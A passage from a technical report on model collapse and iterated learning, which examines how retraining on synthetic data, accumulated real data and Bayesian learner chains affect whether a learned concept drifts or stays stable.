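| Accumulation | 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | – |
| Replacement with a growing data set | 1.0 | 6.2 | 8.8 | – |
| Replacement | 1.0 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Replacement | 0.3 | 6.2 | about 340 | about 19,000 |

The lower temperature turned a gradual decline into complete failure under replacement but made almost no difference under accumulation. Accumulation does not help merely by providing more text, since the model in the run with a growing data set had just as much text and still got worse. Model size mattered little between 9 and 126 million parameters. By the fourth generation of replacement, perplexity had risen by 70 to 93 percent in all four models.

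GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories data, so the "real" data in this loop are just the data it started with.

For linear regression, the effect of each design has an exact formula. Each generation fits a linear rule with $d$ coefficients to $n$ labelled examples, then relabels the same inputs with its own predictions plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error after $t$ generations is

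$$E_t = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1} \times \begin{cases} t & \text{under replacement} \\ \sum_{i=1}^{t} 1/i & \text{under replacement with a growing data set} \\ \sum_{i=1}^{t} 1/i^2 & \text{under accumulation} \end{cases}$$

Under accumulation, the labels from round $i$ make up $1/i$ of the training set, so their noise moves the fitted rule $1/i$ as much as the first round's noise did and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The total therefore never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first model's squared error. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times the first model's with replacement, 5.2 times with a growing data set, and 1.63 times with accumulation.

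Accumulation worked less well for variational autoencoders, which compress images into short codes and generate new ones by decoding random codes. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained them on photographs of faces, the error still rose with accumulation, though slowly. The generated faces continued to vary in obvious ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. The model could still reproduce a photograph of someone wearing glasses or a hat when given one. It had stopped generating rare valid cases of the concept but could still represent them, so a test's result would depend on whether it measured what the model generates or what it can represent.

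The measured drift also depends on which model is the baseline. In a diffusion model of molecule shapes, replacement did most of its damage in the first synthetic round and little afterwards, so using the second model as the baseline would have made the concept look stable.

### Sample size and temperature in long tails

The number of samples per generation matters most when a concept has many rare members. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied data in which the $i$-th most common kind has probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, a pattern that word frequencies roughly follow. A sample of $n$ examples covers roughly the $n^{1/\beta}$ most common kinds. With $\beta = 1.5$, a million examples cover on the order of 10,000 kinds, and doubling the sample increases that number by only about 59 percent. Under replacement, the error from missing the rarer kinds grows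 in proportion to the number of generations.

Lowering the temperature to $\tau$ changes the exponent from $\beta$ to $\beta/\tau$. With $\beta = 1.5$, the hundredth kind is a thousandth as common as the first at a temperature of 1, and a millionth as common at 0.5. If the next model learned that distribution perfectly and again sampled at 0.5, the ratio would fall to one in a trillion. Larger samples would not prevent this decline, because it doesn't come from finite-sample error.

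### How much real data is enough?

A loop can also keep all the real data, discard old synthetic data and add fresh output from the latest model. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, analysed this design with $\lambda$ synthetic examples for each real one. They proved that the model returns to the best fit after a small disturbance if

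$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)<\frac{1}{2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the real distribution and the best model in the family, $\alpha$ measures how sharply the fit worsens away from that model's parameters, and $L$ measures how much this sharpness can vary with the data. If the family contains the real distribution, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the condition is $\lambda < 1/2$, which means less than a third of the training set is synthetic. With one synthetic example for every four real ones, each round of retraining then removes at least two thirds of a small error.

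The theorem assumes unlimited samples and a first model already close to the best fit. A second theorem allows for finite samples but shows only that the model stays near the best fit. The condition is sufficient, but it can be far stricter than necessary. For the mean of a Gaussian, a direct calculation shows that each round multiplies the error by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is below 1 for any finite $\lambda$. Even with nine synthetic examples for every real one, the error shrinks by a tenth per round. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* also concludes, for a simple language model, that keeping the model close to the original distribution requires limiting the amount of synthetic data.

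Bertrand and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned image models, starting each generation from its predecessor's weights. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images. One diffusion model stayed stable on CIFAR-10 even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. On photographs of faces, the same type of model stayed stable only when $\lambda$ was below about 0.5. Without real data, the models diverged on both datasets.

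Precision and recall can change even when the overall score stays steady. In the diffusion models, precision fell and recall rose, so the concept included more wrong members but also covered more of the real ones. A flow-matching model, which generates images by gradually transforming noise, showed the opposite trend on CIFAR-10.

"Recursive stability", the notion that *A Theoretical Perspective* introduces, measures something else: how much a small change in the original real data can alter the model after $i$ generations. For transformers that learn from examples in their input, the bound is proportional to

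$$\frac{(1-r)^i\, B^{(i+1)\ell}}{2n+1}$$

where $r$ is the share of real data, $\ell$ is the number of layers, and $B$ grows with the size of the weights. The power of $B$ can grow exponentially with the number of generations, but enough real data offsets it. If $B = 1.1$, a long loop needs about 68 percent real data with 12 layers and 90 percent with 24, ignoring constant factors. Since this is only an upper bound, actual transformers may need much less. Recursive stability also does not guarantee a correct concept, because a model that ignored its data entirely would have it.

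### When accumulation fails

The bound of $\pi^2/6$ applies to linear regression. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied accumulation for maximum likelihood more generally and proved that all the models can stay close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. Their result requires smoothness, meaning roughly that small changes in the parameters cause only small, regular changes in the probabilities, and enough data to identify the parameters. The number of examples per round need only grow as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations. With high probability, the error is then at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, however long the loop runs.

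Without smoothness, even the second model can be badly wrong. In one construction, the true concept is the range from 0 to 1. The models can also put a little probability on a second range, from 2 to 3, with a spike somewhere inside it that gets much sharper as the second range gains probability. The first model fits the real data almost perfectly. But because the largest example in that data is slightly below 1, the best fit puts a probability of about $1/(4n)$ on the second range.

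There is then about a one-in-five chance that at least one of the next $n$ examples falls between 2 and 3, however large $n$ is. If one does, the next model can greatly increase the likelihood of its training data by placing a very sharp spike on that example, which requires giving the second range a substantial probability. A single edge case so becomes a regular part of the concept, even though the training set still contains every real example.

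Barzilai and Shamir describe their constructions as artificial and think that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. Not all the conditions are necessary, either. The learner that uses the largest number as its limit is perfectly stable under accumulation, even though it violates the condition that every model in the family must allow the same set of outcomes. Still, the counterexamples show that keeping the real data does not guarantee stability by itself, although some earlier work had suggested that it does.

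### A small share of wrong labels

A bounded error can still prevent a model from improving. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied linear regression on a mixture of real data and data with labels from a different, incorrect rule. When there are many more examples than coefficients, the error is approximately

$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

where $n$ is now the total number of examples, $p$ is the synthetic share, and $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the two rules' labels. More data reduces the first term but not the second. If $p$ is 1 percent, $d$ is 100, and both $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ equal 1, the two terms are equal at a million examples. Beyond that, additional data with the same mix helps less and less. If half the data is synthetic, the terms are already equal at 400 examples. A share of bad data that seems harmless in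 a small experiment can therefore limit a much larger one.

This is consistent with the result for accumulation, where the synthetic labels come from models whose errors shrink as the samples grow. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic rule stays equally wrong no matter how much data there is.

*A Tale of Tails* offers a more informative contrast. In its basic model, the synthetic data omit rare cases, but the common ones are labeled correctly. Adding any fixed share of real data eventually restores the usual gains from scale, after a plateau that is longer when the share is smaller. Real data can thus make up for missing members fairly easily, but a fixed share of it only dilutes the error when the synthetic labels are wrong.

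The effect of model size varies. *Strong Model Collapse* predicts that poor synthetic data generally harms larger models more, but that this tendency can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples. Its experiments include language models with 12, 18 and 24 layers trained only on synthetic stories. The larger models did better below 10 billion training tokens and worse above 30 billion.

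The quality of the synthetic data also matters in practice. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of large-scale training on synthetic text does not necessarily hurt a model. Most of the benefits came from rephrased natural text. Textbook-style synthetic text often made performance worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text.

### The dispute over what counts as collapse

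Researchers disagree about these loops partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in use. In linear regression under accumulation, for example, the error after 100 generations is 1.63 times that of the first model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues would not call this collapse, because in their theory collapse means the error grows without limit. Alemohammad and colleagues use the term "MAD" when models move farther from the real distribution, whether or not the distance has a limit.

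Another baseline is a model trained on the same number of real examples. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, define collapse as error that grows without bound relative to this baseline's. After 100 generations of accumulation, the training set is 100 times its original size. That much real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of the first model's. The model trained on accumulated data therefore has more than 160 times the baseline's error, and the ratio keeps growing with the training set.

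Researchers can also describe the same curve in opposite ways. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of face generators on a fixed set of real photographs plus accumulating synthetic ones, and concluded that the real data only delayed the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted the same results as showing that the error levelled off.

Both sides have a reasonable case. If the worry is that future models will become useless, the important thing is that the error stays limited, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues are right that developers need not throw away their old data. But a limited error can still be large. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained purely on real data. Claims that collapse is permanent also depend on the design of the loop. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model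 Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that researchers generally consider it irreversible, but in *A Tale of Tails* even a small amount of real data eventually restores progress.

A test of conservative concepts must measure the distance between a later concept and the one the model first learned, and none of these definitions measures exactly that. Under accumulation, the 9-million-parameter model's perplexity improved from 6.2 to 5.7, so its predictions changed even though it did not collapse. If the model's first concept was wrong, a loop with real data may improve it, and a test of stability would count that improvement as drift.

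### Models that train on one another

A model may also train on the output of other models, as happens when developers collect text from the web. Wu and colleagues represent such a system as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. A stable source is either real data or a model that no longer updates. For linear regression and a broad class of other estimators, a group of models that keeps retraining collapses if no path of arrows reaches it from a stable source. Every model that the group's output reaches, directly or through other models, also collapses.

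A model can therefore collapse even if most of its training data is real. In one example, three models train only on one another, and a fourth trains on real data plus the output of one of the three. The fourth collapses for any fixed share of real data below 100 percent. Conversely, a model that trains only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if all its data ultimately comes from stable sources.

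Adding a single arrow can change the outcome for the whole network. In another example, four models learn directly or indirectly from a fifth that never updates, and none collapses. If the fifth starts to train on one of its students, all five collapse, including one that also receives real data. These results hold in the limit of infinitely many rounds, so the collapse may take a long time to appear.

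*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies networks in which every model has its own real data. Its condition for stability combines how strongly each model amplifies errors in its synthetic data with how much data flows along each connection. One cycle with strong amplification can prevent the whole network from meeting this condition. In experiments with four image models on CIFAR-10, larger shares of synthetic data gave worse image quality, and networks with the same connections behaved differently when the amounts of data flowing along them differed.

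Training on one another's outputs also makes models more alike. Suppose each model uses equal amounts of real and synthetic data, draws the synthetic half equally from all the models, and fits its training mixture exactly. Wei and colleagues' formula then implies that the variance between the models' average outputs is a quarter of the variance between their real data sets. A model that learned "burrito" from one city's restaurants would settle on a concept partly borrowed from other cities, and might then stay at that concept instead of the one it originally learned.

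### Stability that comes from the data

A stability score therefore means little without the loop's settings: what data the loop keeps, how much it generates, how it samples, where each model starts and which other models contribute. Comparing two concepts also requires the same settings for both.

Real data can still keep a bad concept stable through retraining. Bertrand and colleagues proved that with unlimited samples, the model that best fits the real data is a fixed point of their loop at any mix of real and synthetic data. But the best model in a family may fit poorly, as when a single Gaussian is fitted to two clusters.

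The same thing can happen with rules. If Yudkowsky's labelled numbers all stay in the training set, a learner that picks the simplest rule will choose "all odd numbers" in every generation. Likewise, a classifier that retrains on the original scans can keep accepting tiny screwdrivers. Accumulating data gives these loose rules the same perfect score as the closure algorithm's narrow range. Replacing the data removes the original labels that kept the loose rules stable, but with small samples it also shrinks the narrow range. To distinguish the two kinds of concept, a loop would have to withhold the original labels and still generate enough examples each round to keep chance losses small.

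## Does the loop settle on the true concept or on the learner's own bias?

When each generation's outputs replace all earlier data, the loop tends to settle on the learner's own bias. The influence of the original examples fades after the first few generations. Two cognitive scientists proved this in 2007 for an idealized learner. Learners that differ from the ideal can settle on a concept that reflects neither the truth nor their initial bias.

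The proof comes from research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner who learned the same way. Simon Kirby introduced the model to study how languages change. A child learns a language from what other people say, and others then learn from what the child says. Kirby and others wanted to explain why all human languages share certain features, such as building the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. One possible reason is that regular languages are easier to learn from a limited number of utterances, so they survive being passed from one generation to the next. In this report's terms, iterated learning is a self-consuming loop with replacement and no selection.

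### Why the original examples stop mattering

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assumed that every learner follows Bayes' rule. Before seeing any data, the learner gives each possible concept $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$. After seeing data $d$, it gives the concept a posterior probability:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

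A concept has a high posterior probability if it was plausible before the learner saw the data and makes the data likely. The learner picks one concept at random according to these posterior probabilities, then generates data from it for the next learner.

Each learner's concept depends on the past only through the previous learner's concept, which generated the data. Mathematicians call such a sequence a Markov chain. If the chain can get from any concept to any other, and does not return to concepts only at fixed intervals, then its long-run distribution does not depend on where it started. To find that distribution, suppose that one learner's concept follows the prior. The probability that the next learner adopts concept $i$ is then

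$$\sum_d P(i \mid d) \sum_j P(d \mid j)\,P(j) = \sum_d P(i \mid d)\,P(d) = P(i)\sum_d P(d \mid i) = P(i)$$

If one learner's concept follows the prior, the next learner's does too, so the chain settles on the prior. Intuitively, this is because the prior affects every generation, while the original data are a single piece of evidence. The influence of the starting point shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each generation.

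A single run keeps moving among concepts instead of settling on one, and the share of time it spends on each approaches that concept's prior probability. If a learner gives the true concept a prior probability of 10 percent, a long run will spend about 10 percent of its time on that concept, even if the original data identified it beyond doubt.

Griffiths and Kalish define the prior broadly to include everything that makes a concept easier or harder to learn, such as limited memory, experience from other areas and the learning algorithm. For a neural network, that would include its architecture and whatever it learned before the loop began.

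The theorem also assumes that all learners share the same prior and know how the previous learner produced the data. It fails if the chain can get trapped in what Griffiths and Kalish call a sink, a concept that every later learner keeps once one learner has adopted it. "Odd numbers below 100" and "even numbers below 100" are both sinks if the learner considers only those two concepts and never makes mistakes when generating examples, because no example of one fits the other. The chain then keeps whichever concept comes first, even if that concept is loose or the learner considered it improbable.

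### A narrow concept against a broad one

Yudkowsky's odd numbers illustrate the theorem. Suppose a learner considers only two concepts, a narrow one containing the 9 odd numbers from 3 to 19 and a broad one containing the 50 odd numbers below 100. The learner gives them equal prior probability, and each generation passes on examples drawn uniformly at random from its concept.

Start with one example per generation. A learner with the narrow concept produces, say, 13. The narrow concept gives that number a probability of 1/9 and the broad one a probability of 1/50, so the next learner adopts the broad concept with probability

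$$\frac{1/50}{1/9 + 1/50} = \frac{9}{59} \approx 0.153$$

A learner with the broad concept produces a number between 3 and 19 with probability 9/50. The next learner then adopts the narrow concept with probability 50/59. Multiplying the two gives 9/59 again, so the chance of switching is the same in both directions. With $m$ examples it becomes

$$\frac{9^m}{9^m + 50^m}$$

which is about 0.006 for three examples.

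Whether the learner sees one example per generation or three, the chain eventually spends half its time on each concept, as the theorem requires. But the two cases would look very different in a short test. With one example, only 19 percent of runs go ten generations without a switch. With three, 94 percent do, and more than half go a hundred generations without one. The learner and its concepts are the same in both cases, so the extra stability comes entirely from the sample size. With twenty examples, the chance of a switch falls to about one in $10^{15}$ per generation, and the broad concept looks as permanent as the narrow one.

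Bayes' rule implies that, for any two concepts $i$ and $j$, the prior probability of $i$ times the chance of moving from $i$ to $j$ equals the prior probability of $j$ times the chance of moving back. When there are only two concepts, the prior alone therefore determines which is more stable. If the learner gives the broad concept a prior probability of 90 percent and sees one example per generation, it abandons the narrow concept 62 percent of the time and the broad one only 7 percent of the time.

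With more than two concepts, close rivals also matter. Suppose the learner also considers the 7 odd primes from 3 to 19 and gives all three concepts equal prior probability. With one example per generation, it now leaves the nine-number concept about 50 percent of the time and the broad one only 16 percent. When it leaves the nine-number concept, it usually switches to the primes, which lack only 9 and 15, so a test with some tolerance might ignore the change. Under a test that counted every change, the broad concept would appear three times more stable than the nine-number one.

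This counts against the conjecture that conservative concepts survive retraining and loose ones don't. If a learner samples from its posterior, a concept's narrowness doesn't by itself help it survive.

### Learners that pick the best concept

Many learning algorithms choose the single concept with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling. Statisticians call this maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, and Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual training of neural networks can be interpreted as a form of it.

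In the number example, a MAP learner with equal priors chooses the narrow concept whenever all its examples lie between 3 and 19, because the narrow concept makes them more likely. Once it adopts the narrow concept, it never leaves it. In each generation of $m$ examples, it moves from the broad concept to the narrow one with probability $0.18^m$, which is 18 percent for one example and 0.6 percent for three. Every run therefore ends in the narrow concept, even though the priors were equal.

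The conjecture is correct for this learner, at least with small samples, but the result depends on how much data each generation passes on. Suppose the prior favours the broad concept by 20 to 1. With one example, the prior outweighs the evidence, so the learner adopts the broad concept immediately and keeps it. With three examples that all fit the narrow concept, the evidence favours it by about 171 to 1, so the narrow concept is again a sink and every run eventually ends there.

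Griffiths and Kalish found a similar effect in a model with two languages that agree about half of all objects, where speakers make errors 5 percent of the time. If the prior gives one language a probability of 60 percent, then by their formulas a chain of learners who sample spends 60 percent of its time on that language, while a chain of MAP learners spends 95 percent. The MAP figure is the same for any prior between 50 and 95 percent. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that a feature found in nearly every language may come from a very weak bias in the people who learn them. If every run of a retraining loop settles on the same concept, the cause may likewise be a slight bias in the learner.

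### Learners that misread their data

The theorem also assumes that learners know how the examples were chosen. In the number example, 13 favors the narrow concept only because the learner knows that the previous learner drew the number from its own concept. If someone else had picked 13 and asked whether it belonged, the answer "yes" would fit both concepts equally well.

Suppose the learner ignores how the examples arose and considers only which concepts they fit. After any example between 3 and 19, it picks each concept half the time. It switches from the narrow concept to the broad one with probability 0.5 and back with probability 0.09, so it spends about 85 percent of its time on the broad one. Passing on more examples makes this worse, because a larger sample from the broad concept almost always includes a number above 19, while no sample from the narrow concept can rule out the broad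 one.

| Learner | Examples per generation | Chance of leaving narrow | Chance of leaving broad | Long-run time on narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the posterior | 1 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 50% |
| Samples from the posterior | 3 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 50% |
| Picks the most probable concept | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 100% |
| Picks the most probable concept | 3 | 0 | 0.006 | 100% |
| Samples, but ignores how examples arose | 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 15% |
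| Samples, but ignores how examples arose | 3 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.6% |

The three learners have the same prior and consider the same two concepts, but the long-run share of the narrow one ranges from under 1 percent to 100 percent. This difference is relevant to real models because they are trained on different tasks. A generator trained to make its data probable has to spread its probability over everything it might produce, so a broader concept leaves less probability for each example. An ordinary classifier learns only the probability of a label given the input, and that task doesn't penalize a concept for covering more inputs than its positive examples need.

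### Keeping the true concept in the loop

Real data can stop the drift toward the prior. Suppose every learner sees the same original examples $x$ in addition to its predecessor's output, and treats both as independent examples of one concept. The same proof then works with $P(h \mid x)$ in place of $P(h)$. The chain settles on what the learner would have believed after seeing the real data alone, so the synthetic data make no difference in the long run.

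For instance, with equal priors and three real examples between 3 and 19, the chain spends 99.4 percent of its time on the narrow concept. If the broad concept is true, a single real example above 19 rules out the narrow one in every generation. The loop therefore favours the true concept only to the extent that the real data do.

Without real data, the prior can quickly come to dominate. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) discusses a simple model of language change with $n$ equally probable hypotheses, where each generation sees the same amount of data. Learning stops producing anything new after on the order of $\log n \log\log n$ rounds. For a million hypotheses, that is a few dozen rounds, ignoring constant factors.

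One remedy is to pass on more data each time. In the number example, suppose the first learner passes on three examples, the next one four, and so on. If the learners sample from the posterior, the chance that the chain ever leaves the starting concept is below 1 percent. The theorem no longer applies because the chain's switching probabilities change from one generation to the next. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* finds that passing on more data can preserve a single starting hypothesis, but if the first learner is divided between several, ordinary Bayesian learning does not seem able to preserve the weight given to each.

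### What people's categories converge to

If iterated learning ends at the learner's prior, researchers can use it to measure priors they have no other way to observe. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, tried this on people. They used drawings of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small, which gives eight possible amoebae. A "species" was any four of these, so there are 70 species, which fall into six types. A species of the simplest type is defined by one feature, such as a round nucleus. In the type people found hardest to learn in earlier studies, no two members share more than one feature.

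Participants saw two members of a species and chose the species they thought was right from the 15 that contained both. The computer then drew two members from the chosen species and showed them on a later trial, forming a chain in which each participant learned from their own earlier choices. Each person completed six chains of ten rounds, and each chain started from a different type of species.

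All six chains moved toward the same mixture of types, mostly within two or three rounds. One-feature species dominated. They had a total probability of 69 percent under the estimated prior, although they make up only 6 of the 70 species. A second group saw three members instead of two, which left only five possible species each time. Their chains moved much more slowly, as the theorem predicts for larger samples, and had not fully converged after ten rounds.

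A Bayesian model reproduced the average course of the chains with correlations above 0.99 in both experiments. The fit is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because Griffiths and colleagues estimated the prior from the same participants' choices. They also excluded people whose answers looked random under the model, which removed 48 of the 117 participants in the first experiment. But they did not adjust the prior to match the course of the chains, so the model's match to how fast the chains moved is still evidence for the theory.

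One result differed from earlier research. Under the estimated prior, a species of the supposedly hardest type was more probable than a species of any of the three types in the middle. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the symmetry of these species was easier to notice because participants could see all the examples and options at once and did not have to remember anything. The chains therefore measured a bias that depends on both the person and the task.

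The experiments have a more basic limit as a test of conservative concepts. Every species had exactly four members, so participants could prefer simple concepts but not small ones. The same method could test a preference for small concepts if the options varied in size.

Researchers can also run the procedure on a computer model and compare the outcome with people's. *Discovering Inductive Biases in Categorization through Iterated Learning* does this with two classes of models of human categorization. One is prototype models, which classify an item by how much it resembles a typical member of a category.

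### Language models and the "false prior"

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4 without retraining it. Each round was a new prompt, and only a number passed from one round to the next.

In one task they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, they picked a new age at random between 1 and 80 and asked again. They repeated this for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains and took the distribution of answers as GPT-4's prior for male lifespans. The most common answers for lifespans, film running times, baking times and other everyday quantities matched those from earlier experiments with people. GPT-4 was more accurate than people about the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate.

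Zhu and Griffiths also tested one of the recovered priors by using it to predict GPT-4's judgments on new cases. The prior came from chains in which GPT-4 estimated how strongly a protein affects a gene. For proteins that activate a gene, it predicted the new judgments slightly better than a uniform prior did, with a typical error of 0.19 instead of 0.21. For proteins that suppress a gene, its predictions correlated better with GPT-4's judgments, but their typical error was slightly larger, at 0.27 instead of 0.26. The chains had recovered some real information about the model, but the check does not show that they had measured its prior precisely.

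In the coin-flipping task, GPT-4 was told how many of 10 flips had come up heads and predicted the number of heads in another 100. The predicted proportion became the coin's probability of heads for the next 10 simulated flips. As this repeated, most chains ended up with a coin that nearly always landed heads or nearly always landed tails. People had shown the same pattern in earlier experiments, and Zhu and Griffiths interpreted it as a prior that GPT-4 shares with people.

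Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, gave another explanation. Suppose the model has no preference about coins and simply repeats the proportion it sees. After 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. If $\omega_t$ is the number of heads in round $t$, then

$$\omega_{t+1} \sim \text{Binomial}\left(10,\; \frac{\omega_t}{10}\right)$$

This is the same process that removed rare kinds of screwdriver from a loop with replacement. Once a round comes up all heads or all tails, every later round does too. A chain that starts with 7 heads ends at all heads 70 percent of the time and at all tails 30 percent of the time. The average of $\theta(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the proportion of heads, falls by a tenth each round, so the chain gets close to the extremes fast enough to matter in a 12-round experiment.

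Someone who interpreted the final distribution as the model's beliefs would conclude that the model expects most coins to be completely biased. Cui and Yu call this a "false prior". It comes from repeated sampling by a learner whose answers are nearly deterministic.

Their test varies the starting point. A learner that samples from its posterior ends with the same distribution wherever it starts, while the final distribution of a learner that copies proportions depends on the starting point. Cui and Yu ran the coin task on six models from various starting numbers of heads. GPT-4o mini failed the test because the share of its chains that ended at all heads closely followed the starting proportion. Two Claude models from Anthropic and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed, and none of them ended at the extremes. The Claude chains centred on fair coins, and Llama's leaned toward tails. In the lifespan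 task, all six models ended with similar distributions regardless of where they started.

Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so their explanation of its coin result remains a plausible alternative. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains with coins that landed heads 30, 50 or 70 percent of the time. If GPT-4 was copying proportions, the share of chains that end in all heads should rise with the starting rate of heads.

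A model can also pass the test without revealing its prior. GPT-4o ended at all heads from every starting point, apparently because it avoids predicting zero heads. Chains can then leave all tails but not all heads, so they all eventually end at all heads. Cui and Yu attribute this outcome to the procedure rather than to a belief that coins always land heads. The MAP learner in the number example also passes, ending in the narrow concept from either start even though its prior is evenly split. Agreement between starting points therefore doesn't prove that a result is the prior, although disagreement can show that it isn't.

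In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) estimate a model's preferences without using chains, from the probabilities it gives to a fixed list of answers. They assume that the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities is the sum of a constant preference, the evidence in the prompt and some noise, and they estimate the preference from many prompts. They do not assume that the model reasons in a Bayesian way.

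In their first experiment with language models, Cheng and colleagues gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked how many places someone had shifted the alphabet to encrypt them. All 26 answers were equally good because the strings were meaningless, but each model still had its own clear preferences. This method needs no long runs and has no traps, but it requires a list of possible answers, which nobody has for a concept such as "burrito", and an estimate of how strongly each prompt supports each answer.

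### Pictures that drift to lighthouses

Some chains work with open-ended material instead of numbers. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a description, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. They ran each of 100 deliberately varied prompts at seven temperature settings for 100 steps, which gave 700 chains.

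One chain began with a prime minister reading strategy documents, passed through a library and ended at a luxurious room with red furnishings. The other chains also moved away from their original subjects to a limited set of scenes, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and grand interiors. When Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions by similarity, they found 12 groups. The same motifs appeared at every temperature.

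The count of 12 is somewhat uncertain because the sorting method divides any collection into groups, and the researchers chose the number of groups by a rule of thumb. Sorting the final descriptions for each temperature separately gave more groups than sorting all 700 together, mostly between 15 and 20. Some of the 12 groups are also broad, such as "natural landscapes and animals". The evidence that the chains lose their original subjects is much stronger than the evidence that they end at exactly 12 destinations.

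The choice of captioning model explained about 14 percent of the variation in how far a chain moved per step, while the choice of image generator explained only 0.2 percent. This suggests that information is lost or replaced mostly when a picture is turned into 50 words of text. Hintze and colleagues think the motifs reflect the models' training data, which contain many stock and tourist photographs, but this remains a hypothesis because they did not vary the training data. No one has shown that these models sample from a posterior, so the motifs could reflect a prior, a weak preference that the loop amplified, or a trap where the chain got stuck.

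The chains did not stop changing, either. After about 20 steps, they kept changing by a steady amount at each step, though they mostly stayed with the same motif. Milton reports in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* that in runs of up to 1,000 steps, the images became consistent after about 100 steps but sometimes jumped to a different motif several hundred steps later. The number example with three examples per generation behaves similarly, switching on average only once in about 170 generations. A test that stopped after 100 steps could mistake a temporary state for a permanent one.

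Text chains do not always converge. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rephrase a sentence, or translate it into another language and back. Some chains ended up cycling through a few sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment stopped. Repetition could reduce or increase diversity, depending on the temperature and the first sentence.

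### What changes when the model is retrained

All of these experiments with language and image models kept the weights fixed and passed only a number, a sentence or a picture around the loop. They can therefore show where an existing model's preferences lead, but not how those preferences change when the model is retrained on its own output.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations, using 50,000 generated passages per generation. Each generation started again from the same base model, so every learner had the same prior, as the theorem requires. One set of runs began with ordinary text, and another with text from an artificial grammar that had no irregular forms.

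A score measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structures, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. With ordinary text, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With the artificial text, it started at 0.52, rose slightly to 0.54 and fell to 0.33. Two very different starting points led to nearly the same score, as expected if the loop is moving toward a bias of the base model.

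That is suggestive, but a single score can match even when much else differs. The models also generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and left out the least likely words. This kind of sampling narrows a distribution by itself, so it may explain some of the shared decline.

Guo and colleagues regard the rise and fall as evidence for a theory that pressure to be learnable first makes language more systematic and then, without pressure to communicate, makes it degenerate. They argue that ordinary model collapse would produce only a decline. But a chain that is simply approaching its prior can also move through intermediate states. In the second amoeba experiment, chains that started from the supposedly hardest type of species moved first toward another complicated type and only later toward the one-feature species, as the Bayesian model predicted. When scores rise and then fall, a concept can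 pass close to its starting score while it is still changing, so a stability test that compares only the first and last generations may miss the drift.

In *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, each generation also restarted from the initial model. The traits that faded moved back toward that model's original behavior, which is the direction the theorem predicts.

Many loops instead start training each generation from the previous generation's weights, as Bertrand and colleagues did with their image models. The learners then do not share a prior, because each one inherits a bias that earlier training has changed. The theorem does not determine where such a loop ends, and a bias measured before the loop starts may not predict it.

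## What happens when a model labels its own training examples?

When a model labels its own training examples, its concept can widen, narrow or become more accurate. The outcome depends largely on whether the labelling errors are random or all in the same direction.

In self-training, as in Zhang and Chen's loop, the examples come from outside and the model supplies only the labels. A rare kind of screwdriver therefore cannot vanish from the data, but the model can mislabel it as something else. The concept can also spread to things that a model generating screwdrivers would never have made, because the unlabelled pool contains chisels, spoons and other objects.

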